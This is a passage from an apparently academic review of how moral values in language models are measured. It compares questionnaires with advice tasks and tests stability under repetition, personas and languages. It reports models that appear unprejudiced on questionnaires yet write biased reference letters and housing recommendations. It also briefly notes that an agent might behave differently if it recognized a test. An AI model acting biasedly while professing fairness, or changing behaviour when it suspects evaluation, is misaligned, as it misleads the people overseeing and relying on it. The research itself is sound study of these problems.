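The results for sexism and racism were more striking, and the tasks were closer to real actions. To test for sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men matched in age and occupation. A program then counted words that earlier research had linked to gender stereotypes, such as "confident" and "leader". To test for racism, they had the models recommend neighborhoods to users who differed only in race, and measured whether white users were sent to better-off areas.

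The questionnaire scores had moderate to strong negative correlations with the results of these tasks. Models that appeared less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in letters and recommendations. Larger Qwen 2.5 models generally scored better on the racism questionnaire, but the measure of racial bias in housing rose steadily with size, from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest.

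The questionnaires would have misled anyone who used them to choose the least biased model. The Mannheim team suggests that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger behavior learned in safety training, whereas a request for a letter does not. Differences in ability between models may also partly explain the housing results. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had a bias score of 0.01, possibly because it knew too little about the neighborhoods to treat anyone differently. A small model could also have more trouble with the questionnaire, in which case a negative correlation would partly reflect model size.

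The team studied only one task for each construct. A model that writes biased letters might write unbiased stories, and answers to a different set of moral dilemmas might match MFQ scores more closely.

### Advice based on the questionnaire's own statements

Questionnaires and practical tasks may disagree simply because they cover different topics. The MFQ has no items about product upgrades, for example. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by basing each practical test item on a questionnaire statement. It covers empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. These are not moral foundations, but some of the statements are about protecting less fortunate people or challenging authority, which the MFQ also covers.

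The researchers first changed each statement into one about giving advice. "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people should do this. A language model then wrote realistic scenarios with two possible actions, one that followed the recommendation and one that went against it. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three approved. Ten more people chose which action they thought was better in each.

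The team collected 20 free-text answers to each scenario from each of 25 models. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the answers by which of the two actions they recommended, and its labels matched human labels in all 100 cases the researchers checked. The models' self-reports predicted their advice poorly. For instance, many models agreed that one should think before acting but often recommended the impulsive option.

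A difference in topic is a less likely explanation here than in the Mannheim study, because the scenarios came from the questionnaire statements. But the instructions told the models to commit to one action, so the results show what they recommend when a user insists on a clear answer. A model that would normally discuss both options might look more impulsive in this test than in ordinary conversations.

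Random variation does not explain the gap well either. Even when people were evenly divided between the two actions, a model typically recommended the same one in more than 90% of its answers. Models from different companies also agreed with one another, and in a comparison of ten models from different families, agreement never fell below 83%. If models in general give such similar advice, this helps explain why the Mannheim team found so little variation for the MFQ to predict.

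### Stated values and choices in 3,000 scenarios

Unlike these studies, *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave people both the questionnaire and the practical task, for Schwartz's ten values. The researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote ten possible actions for every post, one per value. The researchers used these to make VALACT-15K, a dataset of 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four actions that represented different values.

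In one scenario, a separated mother is upset that the father of her three-year-old son plans to introduce him to a new partner without consulting her. She could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify their agreement, focus on the fun her son will have, or appeal to family traditions.

Ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, answered the PVQ-40 and chose actions in the scenarios. Each of 55 people recruited in the United States received about 110 of the scenarios, and 47 of them passed the attention checks. The researchers centered the questionnaire scores in the usual way. For the scenarios, they calculated how often each respondent chose each value and subtracted 10%, the share expected by chance. This gave every respondent two profiles of ten numbers each.

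The correlation between stated values and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap" that models share with people. The choices were hypothetical, so the study did not measure actions.

The difference between 0.32 and 0.41 is too small to interpret. The figures appear to compare average profiles of the two groups, and with only ten values, even a correlation of 0.41 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.8. Averages could also match perfectly even if the people who said they valued power most were not the ones who chose it most often.

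The average profiles of the people and the models were also very similar, with correlations of 0.91 on the PVQ and 0.99 in the scenarios. So the same values were over- or underrepresented in both groups' choices. One possible reason is that some values lead to more sensible actions than others. In the scenario about the separated parents, many respondents would probably propose a meeting whatever they valued most, because it is likely to solve the problem. If so, the gap reflects the test more than any failure by either group to live up to its values.

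The scenarios produced steadier results than the questionnaire. Across five versions of the prompt, the standard deviation of the models' scores averaged 9.3% of the mean on the PVQ and 2.5% in the scenarios. Some of this advantage comes from averaging over 15,000 questions instead of 40. But the steadier results mean that unstable choices by the models probably don't explain the low correlation. The people were less consistent, repeating their choice in 69.4% of the scenarios they saw twice.

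In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues assigned a value to four of the models. When asked which action best reflected that value, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. They were less accurate when they had to answer as a person who held the value strongly. Gemini's accuracy fell the most, by an average of 3.9%. Someone who values achievement doesn't always choose the most ambitious option, so a realistic imitation of that person should sometimes get the question "wrong". This is a simpler explanation for such a small drop than the resistance to role-play that the researchers describe.

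### From stated choices to actions

An AI agent can send messages, edit files or move money through software tools, so its values can have effects even if no one acts on its advice. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models avoided obvious bias in their written answers but made biased decisions when acting as agents. This resembles the contrast between the racism questionnaire and the housing recommendations.

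Researchers can also borrow behavioral tests from psychology. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) combines the PVQ-40 with several measures of behavior in simulated populations. In one, the Paired Charity Game, the respondent weighs personal gain against a contribution that helps others. Another asks how likely the respondent is to donate to various causes, which is self-report, like the PVQ-40.

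Even the game has a weakness when a language model plays it, because the model, unlike a person, loses nothing by giving money away. The same problem affects an experiment in which Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-3 pledge money to Save the Children. GPT-3 has no money, so a generous pledge may reflect what generous people write more than any willingness to give money up.

For a more informative test based on the payroll example, a researcher could give the agent a simulated payroll system, a bonus budget and records of each employee's work, without mentioning fairness, and record the payments it enters. The researcher would also need a control task with exact instructions for dividing the money, to tell an unfair preference from a mistake in arithmetic. The test would have to be repeated with instructions from several employers, because an agent told to reward the sales team may pay that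 team more whatever the agent's MFQ score.

Such a test would measure fairness in only one kind of work. The agent might also behave differently if it recognized the simulation as a test, which is a problem with the questionnaires too.

### How large the gap is in people

People often fail to act on their stated values, and psychologists still use questionnaires. A weak link between scores and behavior would therefore not be a special defect of language models. Two of the studies allow a rough comparison:

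| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in vignette ratings explained by the MFQ | 17% to 38% | 1% to 10% |
| Variation in scenario choices explained by the PVQ-40 | 17% | 10% |

The second row squares the correlations that Huang and colleagues reported. The link is weaker in the models in both rows, but neither row is good evidence of a difference. The figures from Nunes and colleagues compare differences between people with differences between runs of one model. For a matched comparison, a researcher would have to test one person a hundred times or give both questionnaires to many different models. The PVQ figures use the same design for people and models but are too uncertain to show a difference.

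The size of such correlations also depends on how much behavior the researcher averages. The very small correlation that Song and colleagues found in people, for example, was for ratings of single responses. Averaging a hundred choices will usually give a higher correlation, because chance influences on each choice partly cancel out.

The Mannheim study makes the right comparison, since it ranks different models much as psychologists rank different people. But its human participants only filled in questionnaires, so it has no human figure for the link between MFQ scores and advice. For sexism, it cites earlier work in which people with higher scores rated female job applicants more negatively. Among the models, the correlation was reversed. A weak positive correlation can still be of some use for comparing groups, but choosing a model by its score when the correlation is negative leads to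 the wrong choice.

Researchers also have less need for questionnaires when studying models than when studying people. Psychologists rely on them partly because observing hundreds of people making moral decisions is slow, expensive and intrusive. With a model, a researcher can collect advice on thousands of dilemmas, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did, and score it directly.

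## What stays the same across repetitions, personas, languages and models

A moral profile that predicts little about a model's advice could still be a stable property of the model, and there is a good case that some profiles are stable. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, 15 models answered the MFQ without a persona, and 14 scored higher on both care and fairness than on any of the other three foundations. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues found a similar pattern with vignettes in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*. All six of their models rated violations of care and fairness as more wrong, on average, than violations of loyalty, authority and purity. In the rankings that Neuman and colleagues collected, care nearly always came first and purity always came last.

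Random errors wouldn't produce the same pattern with different models, instruments and research teams. Supporters of moral profiles can add that repeated runs usually agree, that some scores barely change when the model adopts different personas, and that models from the same company resemble one another.

A pattern that nearly all models share can't distinguish one model from another. It could come from similar training text or from a shared tendency to give approved answers. A profile specific to one model should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed and differ from other models' profiles by more than the measurement error.

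### Repeated runs

Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, had nine model families rank five responses to each of seven everyday dilemmas, from most to least ethical. In one dilemma, a colleague has made a spreadsheet error in a report that management has already praised, and the responses range from reporting the mistake immediately to leaving it in place. They shuffled the responses before each request and ran the questionnaire three to six times per family, 44 times in all.

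They measured consistency with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They then rescaled the average:

C = 100 × (τ + 1) / 2

C is the percentage of response pairs that keep their order from one run to the next. It averaged 90.3% and ranged from 85.7% for MiniMax to 96.2% for Claude. Five responses form ten pairs, so two runs that differed only in the order of two neighboring responses would score 90%.

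Random rankings would score 50%, but a model can score much higher with little moral consistency. Suppose a model always ranks the same response first and the same one last, and orders the middle three at random. Seven of the ten pairs never change, and the other three agree half the time, so the model scores 85%. Consistently choosing the same last response can be easy, since most people could pick out the worst response to the spreadsheet error.

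To turn rankings into profiles, the researchers compared them with five reference orders, one each for practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance. A response gets 5 points for first place and 1 for last, and A is the sum of the products of its points in the two orders:

score = 100 × (A − 35) / 20

A perfect match scores 100, a complete reversal 0 and a random ranking 50 on average. Every family scored at least 72 on every virtue, with its highest score on practical wisdom. A single ranking can match five orders this well only if the orders resemble one another, so the five virtues are far from independent. On justice, MiniMax, Claude, GPT and Qwen scored between 82.9 and 83.8, but each family's largest margin of error was between 3.6 and 4.8 points. The profiles therefore don't separate these four families on justice, even though the rankings were repeatable.

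Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, asked 35 people and 12 models to rank 140 statements about values against one another. In this method, called a Q-sort, respondents place a fixed number of statements in each of nine columns, scored from −4 to +4. Since every respondent assigns the same set of scores, a habit of agreeing can't raise the whole profile as it does on the MFQ.

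Each model sorted the statements ten times at each of two temperatures. At temperature 0, the average correlation between two sorts was 0.47 for GPT-5.1, 0.73 for GPT-5.2, 0.997 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.00 for two of the smaller Qwen 3 models. A model doesn't need to have values to get a perfect correlation, because one that returned the statement numbers in the order of the list would also score 1.00 as long as the list stayed the same.

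The researchers also reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1. The average profiles from different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Each average came from just three sorts, but this doesn't explain such low correlations. If single sorts correlate at 0.47, averages of three should correlate at about 0.73 when the wording makes no difference.

The main comparison with people is harder to interpret because Zheng and colleagues derived the human value structure from differences between people, but each model's structure from differences between its own runs. The experiment by Nunes and colleagues had the same mismatch. Zheng and colleagues couldn't compute a structure for models that gave the same ranking every time. They also ran a simpler check, comparing each model's average ranking with the three main viewpoints among the people. The correlation with the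 closest viewpoint had a median of 0.14 and never exceeded 0.33, so the very stable models were not reproducing any of these human viewpoints.

### Choices that don't contradict one another

A model can also be consistent in that its choices fit together when the available answers change. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) tested 39 models for this in October 2024. The models first rated five statements from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Then, in each of 160 rounds, the models chose from 100 possible sets of answers to the five statements. The sets changed each round, so a model's preferred answers were often unavailable.

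If a model chooses set A when set B is available, and later chooses B when A is available, its choices are inconsistent. Any respondent whose choices are never inconsistent in this way, either directly or through a chain of choices, behaves as if maximizing a fixed utility function, which assigns a value to every set of answers. Economists apply the same test to shoppers as prices change.

Seror scored 39 models on an index of consistency and compared each score with those of 1,000 simulations that picked at random from the same lists. Seven models scored higher than 95% of their simulations, and two scored higher than 99%. About two models would pass the 95% test by luck, so seven is more than chance would explain. The other 32 were not clearly different from random choice. Several models always chose "Option 1", and one Mistral model's output included a note that its answer was just a random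 selection.

The test may be too strict, because the 100 random options sometimes leave out the answers a consistent model would have picked. Passing it also doesn't show strong moral views. Seror estimated the ideal answers of the seven models that passed and found them close to neutral, between 2.2 and 3.06. Random picks would also average about 2.5, because the rounds cover the scale symmetrically. One of the seven, Llama 3.2 1B, had answered 0 to all five statements when asked directly, yet its estimated ideal answers were between 2.2 and 2.8.

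### Repeated vignettes and longer periods

Oliver and colleagues gave six models the same 90 vignettes five times, in a different order each time. For stability they used the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between vignettes, as opposed to differences between runs. It was 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also reported Cronbach's alphas of 0.84 to 0.94, which look better because they describe the average of all five runs:

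α = 5 × ICC / (1 + 4 × ICC)

For GPT-4, an ICC of 0.77 gives an alpha of 0.94. This alpha is calculated across runs instead of questionnaire items, so it doesn't show whether the vignettes about a moral foundation measure the same thing.

The ICC varied greatly between foundations. GPT-4's was 0.84 for purity but 0.46 for loyalty, and Gemini's was only 0.05 for loyalty. A low ICC can result from uniform ratings as well as from erratic answers. If a model gives almost every loyalty vignette the same mild rating, the ratings vary so little between vignettes that a few changed answers can bring the ICC close to zero. The average loyalty score might still be very stable.

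All five runs took place within five hours, so they don't show whether the results would hold a month later. In Himmelreich's trolley experiment, GPT-4o's answers changed within nine days even though the dated version of the model stayed the same. To measure stability over time, researchers would have to repeat the whole test at intervals and record any changes to the system.

### Robustness and susceptibility under personas

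A persona prompt is a stronger test than repetition because it gives the model a reason to answer differently. The persona benchmark that opened this section's case for stable profiles, *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, separates two effects. Its 15 models answered the 30 MFQ items as each of 100 personas, ten times per persona, at a temperature of 0.1. Let σ_pq be the standard deviation of the ten answers to item q under persona p. Moral robustness is the inverse of the average:

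R = 1 / σ̄, where σ̄ = (1 / |P||Q|) × Σ_p Σ_q σ_pq

P is the set of personas and Q the set of items. Moral susceptibility measures how much the answers differ between personas:

S = (1 / |Q|) × Σ_q τ_q

where τ_q is the standard deviation of the personas' average answers to item q. If a model always answers 5 as a priest and 1 as a gambler, σ̄ is 0 and robustness is infinite, while susceptibility is 2. High robustness therefore doesn't mean that a model resists the persona. It means that the model gives the same answer each time it plays the same persona.

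| Family | Models | Robustness (R) | Average spread between repeats (1/R) | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92–108 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10–28 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 10–14 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.25–0.31 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77–0.92 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most robust model, had a robustness score (R) 33 times higher than the least robust ones. The spread in its answers was 0.01 points on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.3 for theirs. R is the inverse of this spread, so it magnifies differences between small numbers. It also depends on temperature, since the spread disappears and R becomes infinite as the temperature approaches 0. In all 15 models, changing the persona moved the answers more than repeating the prompt did.

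Sonnet 4.5 is also the only model whose care and fairness scores were not both higher than its other scores. Without a persona, it scored 2.0 on care, loyalty and authority, 2.5 on purity and 3.0 on fairness, with a standard error of 1.0 for fairness. Ten runs on a scale from 0 to 5 can't produce a standard error that large, so the fairness score must be based on fewer values, possibly because the model declined to rate most of the items. The persona results exclude every persona for which a model left an item without a valid rating, so a very high robustness score describes only the personas for which the model rated every item.

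The personas changed the scores for some foundations much more than others. Averaged over the models, the purity score was 1.95 without a persona, 4.40 with one persona and 1.02 with another. The care score was 4.11 without a persona, 4.20 with the first persona and 2.91 with the second. The researchers picked these personas because they caused large shifts, so the figures show possible rather than typical effects.

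### The inertia study

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, looked for answers that hold across many personas. They gave seven models the MFQ and a version of the PVQ. Each model answered as 200 randomly generated people, who differed in age, sex, income, education, job, religion, ethnic group and country. The researchers repeated this with two more sets of 200. For each foundation d, they calculated

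I(d) = 1 − H(p_d) / log₂ 6

where p_d is the distribution of answers over the six options and H is its entropy. This inertia index is 1 if every answer is the same, 0 if the answers are spread evenly over the six options, and 0.61 if they are split evenly between two. A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the answers with and without personas. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and rises as they move apart.

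| Foundation | Inertia index | Divergence from the answers without a persona | Answers on two neighboring options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91% |
| Care | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89% |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62% |

Care and fairness were the most stable foundations in all seven models. Lee and colleagues conclude that models have built-in values that personas can't easily override, and suggest that training for safety and fairness reinforces them. They consider this stability desirable for harm and fairness but not for values that vary between cultures, because a model that answers the same way for everyone would misrepresent many people.

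The finding is plausible, but one part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The three sets of personas are random samples of 200 from the same pool of imaginary people. Each model's average answers correlated at about 0.99 between the sets, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the pattern comes from the model. But a model that imitated every person perfectly would also give nearly the same averages for each set, much as two large polls of the same country do. The correlation shows that 200 personas are enough for a precise average.

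The table is better evidence, although it has no human figures for comparison. Real people of different ages, incomes and occupations may also agree that it is terrible to hurt a defenseless animal, so a model that ignores these details on the care items may be imitating them correctly. Personas did affect the answers when a detail was clearly relevant. In a test of three models, the average score for tradition on the PVQ was 2.48 for non-religious personas and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians, while the persona's sex made almost no difference to any value. As Lee and colleagues note, the models may be reproducing stereotypes.

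The researchers also shuffled the MFQ items for 60 personas to test for order effects. They report a correlation of 0.77 between the original and shuffled versions and describe the pattern as stable. But the five foundation scores they publish correlate at only about 0.49, so the higher figure presumably comes from more detailed data. The differences between foundations, which make up the moral profile, also became much smaller when the order changed. Relative to each version's overall average, care fell from +0.60 to +0.14, authority rose from −0.54 to −0.08, and fairness rose from −0.29 to +0.04.

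### Why another study found high variance

Münker (2024), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, came to a seemingly opposite conclusion, that models answer the MFQ inconsistently and that personas make this worse. He told open-weight models to answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, or gave them no persona, and repeated each questionnaire 50 times. The average variance was 0.150 without a persona, 0.184 with the liberal persona, 0.237 with the conservative one and 0.372 with the moderate one. Mixtral 8x7B was the most consistent model, at 0.030, and Qwen 72B the least, at 0.425.

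This variance measures how much the answers change when the same model plays the same persona again. It corresponds to low robustness in the persona benchmark, while Lee and colleagues studied how answers are distributed across different personas. A model can easily give noisy answers to each prompt and still show a steady preference for care when a researcher averages hundreds of them.

The settings also explain some of the difference. Münker ran the models with their default settings, which usually allow more random sampling than a temperature of 0.1. His average variance of 0.236 corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a point. The average for moderates is high largely because of Qwen 72B, whose variance with that persona was 1.122. Without Qwen, the moderate average would be about 0.25, roughly the same as for conservatives. Münker's example prompt also lists labels from 0 to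 5 but asks for a number from 1 to 5, which leaves out "strongly disagree". This could distort the profile of any persona that rejects some statements.

Münker's liberal personas matched real liberals more closely than his conservative personas matched real conservatives, with average squared errors of 0.67 and 0.97. So a model's answers under a persona can be stable but inaccurate. Changing the persona or the scoring method can also change the result. In Andersen and Dichas's study, whether one model passed the attention check depended on the persona. Song and colleagues' personas moved questionnaire profiles in a humanlike direction but did not do the same for the probabilities of realistic responses.

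### Languages

If a model's moral profile belongs to the model, it should not depend on whether the questions are in English or Arabic. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, tested this with the MFQ-2 in eight languages. Four models, all of which are now old, completed the questionnaire 100 times in each language. Aksoy compared English, French, Spanish and Russian, as languages of Western societies, with Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. The last column of this table adds the average of the six scores, which run from 1 to 5:

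| Model and languages | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Western | 4.64 | 2.59 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 3.59 | 3.47 | 3.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, other | 4.27 | 3.08 | 3.96 | 3.60 | 3.81 | 3.21 | 3.65 |
| GPT-3.5, Western | 4.70 | 2.66 | 4.23 | 3.81 | 3.58 | 3.37 | 3.73 |
| GPT-3.5, other | 4.07 | 2.74 | 3.30 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.28 |
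| Mistral NeMo, Western | 3.97 | 2.66 | 3.43 | 3.14 | 3.26 | 2.84 | 3.22 |
| Mistral NeMo, other | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.83 | 2.68 | 2.99 | 2.60 | 2.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Western | 4.04 | 2.42 | 3.54 | 3.36 | 3.43 | 2.79 | 3.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other | 3.59 | 2.19 | 3.08 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.60 | 2.81 |

Aksoy interprets the differences as cultural bias and as a sign that models adapt to the language. However, three of the four models gave lower scores on almost every measure in the second group of languages, with averages dropping by about 0.45 points. This looks at least partly like a different use of the answer scale. Llama's care score, for example, fell from 4.04 to 3.59 but stayed almost exactly 0.78 points above the model's own average. Centering the scores, as researchers do with the PVQ, would remove that difference.

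Other differences remain. Llama's authority score went from slightly above its average to slightly below it. GPT-4o-mini used the scale similarly in both groups, but in the second group it put more weight on equality and authority and less on care.

Despite these changes, care was the highest score and equality the lowest in all eight rows, which is evidence for a stable order. But a profile also depends heavily on the questionnaire, since whether the model "values fairness" depends on which kind of fairness the items describe. On the original MFQ, which has a single fairness score, GPT-4o-mini scored 4.73 out of 5 for fairness in the persona benchmark. The MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality and proportionality, and there equality was the model's lowest score and proportionality its second highest.

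The statistical tests can't show that language itself caused the differences. With 100 runs per language, even small gaps become highly significant, but the questionnaire had only one version in each language, and a different English wording might have changed the scores just as much. Researchers would need several versions per language to separate the effect of language from the effect of wording. English differed little from most of the other languages but more from Spanish, particularly on proportionality, loyalty and authority, which doesn't fit a simple division between Western and other languages.

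Aksoy also compared the models with 100 people for each of six languages. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for loyalty and authority, for instance, did not differ significantly from people's. But these tests pooled the languages, so scores that were too high in one language and too low in another could cancel out. In Japanese, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 differed substantially from the human answers.

### Differences between models

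*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* compares 21 models from six companies using 116 vignettes. The models ranked the foundations in broadly the same order as Americans had in an earlier survey, but they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings. The paper suggests this could be because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies deliberately train for.

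Models from the same company tended to have similar profiles. Within most companies, the larger and newer models were also further from the human average. This would be a useful regularity if it held for other instruments, and the MFQ scores in the persona benchmark allow a partial check:

| Model, without a persona | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano (smallest) | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
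| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.50 | 4.72 | 2.57 | 2.32 | 1.37 |
| GPT-4.1 (largest) | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 |

Scores for loyalty, authority and purity fall steadily as the models get larger, consistent with the vignette results. GPT-4o and its smaller version show the same pattern, as do the two Llama 4 models. The trend does not hold for every company, since the larger model in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family scores higher on all three. The smallest model's flat profile could also come from a poor understanding of the items or a tendency to choose similar numbers.

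One detail of the scoring may have exaggerated the differences between companies. For OpenAI's non-reasoning models and all xAI models, the vignette score is the sum of the ratings of the three most likely answers, each multiplied by its probability. The published formula doesn't rescale these probabilities to sum to one, so if the three answers cover 95% of the probability, the score is about 5% too low. The other companies' scores are averages of ten sampled answers, so they aren't affected. The distortion is probably small, because models usually put most of their probability on one or two answers.

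In the smaller vignette study by Oliver and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 was the strictest model, with an average wrongness rating of 2.69 on a scale from 0 to 4, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient, at 2.10. The other four were between 2.26 and 2.29, so close that their order could easily change with a different set of vignettes. Oliver and colleagues nevertheless use the models' profiles to propose sending questions about harm or purity to DeepSeek and questions about fairness to GPT-4. The profiles are weak support for such a system because they come from one prompt and the study did not test the advice itself.

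### Disagreement in 300,000 value conflicts

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and other organizations, studied differences between models without using a questionnaire. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write user requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes needs a paragraph that presents a 50% saving on IT costs as guaranteed, with no caveats. Many requests also had two more versions, one favoring each value.

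Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded freely. Claude 4 Opus then wrote a scale for each request, from 0 for responses that strongly oppose a value to 6 for those that strongly favor it, and placed the twelve responses on it. The measure of disagreement was

D = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores for the two values. If half the models score 1 and the other half 5 on one of the values, D is at least 2. In more than 220,000 of over 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged substantially.

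The models' priorities often differed by developer. Claude models prioritized ethical responsibility, Gemini emphasized emotional depth more, and OpenAI's models and Grok favored efficiency. The pattern was more mixed for some values, such as social equity and personal growth. These results make it hard to argue that all models share one moral profile. But the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke conflict, so the results don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. One of the twelve models also did the scoring, and it may detect some values more readily in responses written in its own style.

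### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

Similarities between models from the same company suggest that training gives models lasting values. In the persona benchmark, model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness, measured on a logarithmic scale, and size had no systematic effect. The researchers infer that robustness depends mainly on later training, such as training on human ratings. They attribute susceptibility to earlier training on large amounts of text, because susceptibility varied less and its differences between families were not statistically significant.

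Neither inference comes from a training experiment. Models in the same family also share training text, design and the software that serves them, so the family effect could have several causes. Family membership still accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, and with only 15 models a real effect could fail to reach statistical significance. The 2025 vignette study also cannot identify which stage of training produced the companies' profiles.

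Song and colleagues used a more direct method, comparing models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning raised the models' questionnaire scores for kindness more consistently than it raised the probabilities of matching responses.

Zhang and colleagues found that five OpenAI models disagreed strongly in 26,295 scenarios, even after the researchers had removed near-duplicates. OpenAI trains its models to follow a published specification of principles and rules, and if this gave them a common set of values, they should settle unfamiliar conflicts in similar ways. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, two Anthropic models of the same generation, disagreed strongly in 9,245 scenarios.

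The researchers then had three models judge whether the OpenAI responses followed the specification. All five responses passed in 76.1% of a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, but in only 17.9% of 1,000 scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. All five failed in 1.1% of the first sample and 5.1% of the second.

Not all of these failures are evidence that training failed to carry over. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the principles differently. Some principles also contradicted each other in the scenarios. A model could have learned to value both honesty and helpfulness but have no consistent way to choose between them when a user asks for a misleading paragraph. Two such models could score the same on both values in a questionnaire and still give that user opposite answers.

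## How to separate a model's moral dispositions from the effects of the method

When a questionnaire and an advice task give a model different profiles, the model may have no settled priorities, or one of the methods may mostly measure something else, such as a habit of agreeing. The disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Psychologists have the same problem with people, and in 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and examining all the correlations together.

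### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The resulting table is the multitrait-multimethod matrix. In this invented example, a researcher measures care and authority in 40 models, using both the MFQ and advice on dilemmas. The diagonal shows how reliable each measure is, and the other numbers are correlations across the 40 models:

| | Care, MFQ | Authority, MFQ | Care, advice | Authority, advice |
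|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, MFQ | 0.95 | | | |
| Authority, MFQ | 0.60 | 0.94 | | |
| Care, advice | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.85 | |
| Authority, advice | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

If the scores reflected general dispositions, scores for the same construct would correlate more strongly across methods than scores for different constructs do within one method. Instead, the correlations across methods are only 0.15 for care and 0.20 for authority, while different constructs correlate at 0.60 and 0.45 within one method. A model's authority score on the MFQ is easier to predict from its care score on the MFQ than from its advice about authority. Unreliable measurement can't explain the low correlations across methods, because reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.80 would allow a correlation of up to 0.87.

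The matrix tests convergent validity and discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different constructs stay distinct. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied both tests to language models. It required a trait's correlation across two instruments to exceed its correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. But both instruments were personality questionnaires, so a habit of agreeing or of giving socially approved answers could have raised the correlation between them. The test is more informative when the methods have little in common.

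Different methods of measuring the same trait can agree closely in some settings. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.73 across methods when models imitate users. Some traits, such as creative imagination, often failed tests of whether they were distinct from other traits. The models were playing personas, so the result is weak evidence of how a model behaves without one.

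*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic ways of scoring psychological traits and found an average correlation of only 0.06 between their scores for the same trait. Disagreement like this can come from the scoring, even if the respondent is perfectly consistent.

### Dividing the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, puts a number on each source of variation. Suppose a researcher measures fairness in many models by several methods and repeats each measurement. The total variance of the scores is

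σ²(total) = σ²(model) + σ²(method) + σ²(model × method) + σ²(error)

The model component of the variance is how much models differ when their scores are averaged over all methods. The method component covers shifts that affect every model equally, as when all models score higher on a questionnaire than on an advice task. The model × method interaction is large when the differences between models depend on the method, as when one model looks fairer on the questionnaire and another looks fairer in its advice. Error is the variation between repeated runs.

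The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that would carry over to other methods of the same kind:

G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × method)/k + σ²(error)/(kn)]

where k is the number of methods and n the number of runs with each. Cronbach's alpha estimates a similar coefficient in which only the items vary, as *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) notes. Alpha takes no account of differences between methods.

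Suppose that the model component is 0.10, the interaction 0.80 and the error 0.10. These invented figures describe a highly repeatable questionnaire that reveals almost nothing about the model under other methods:

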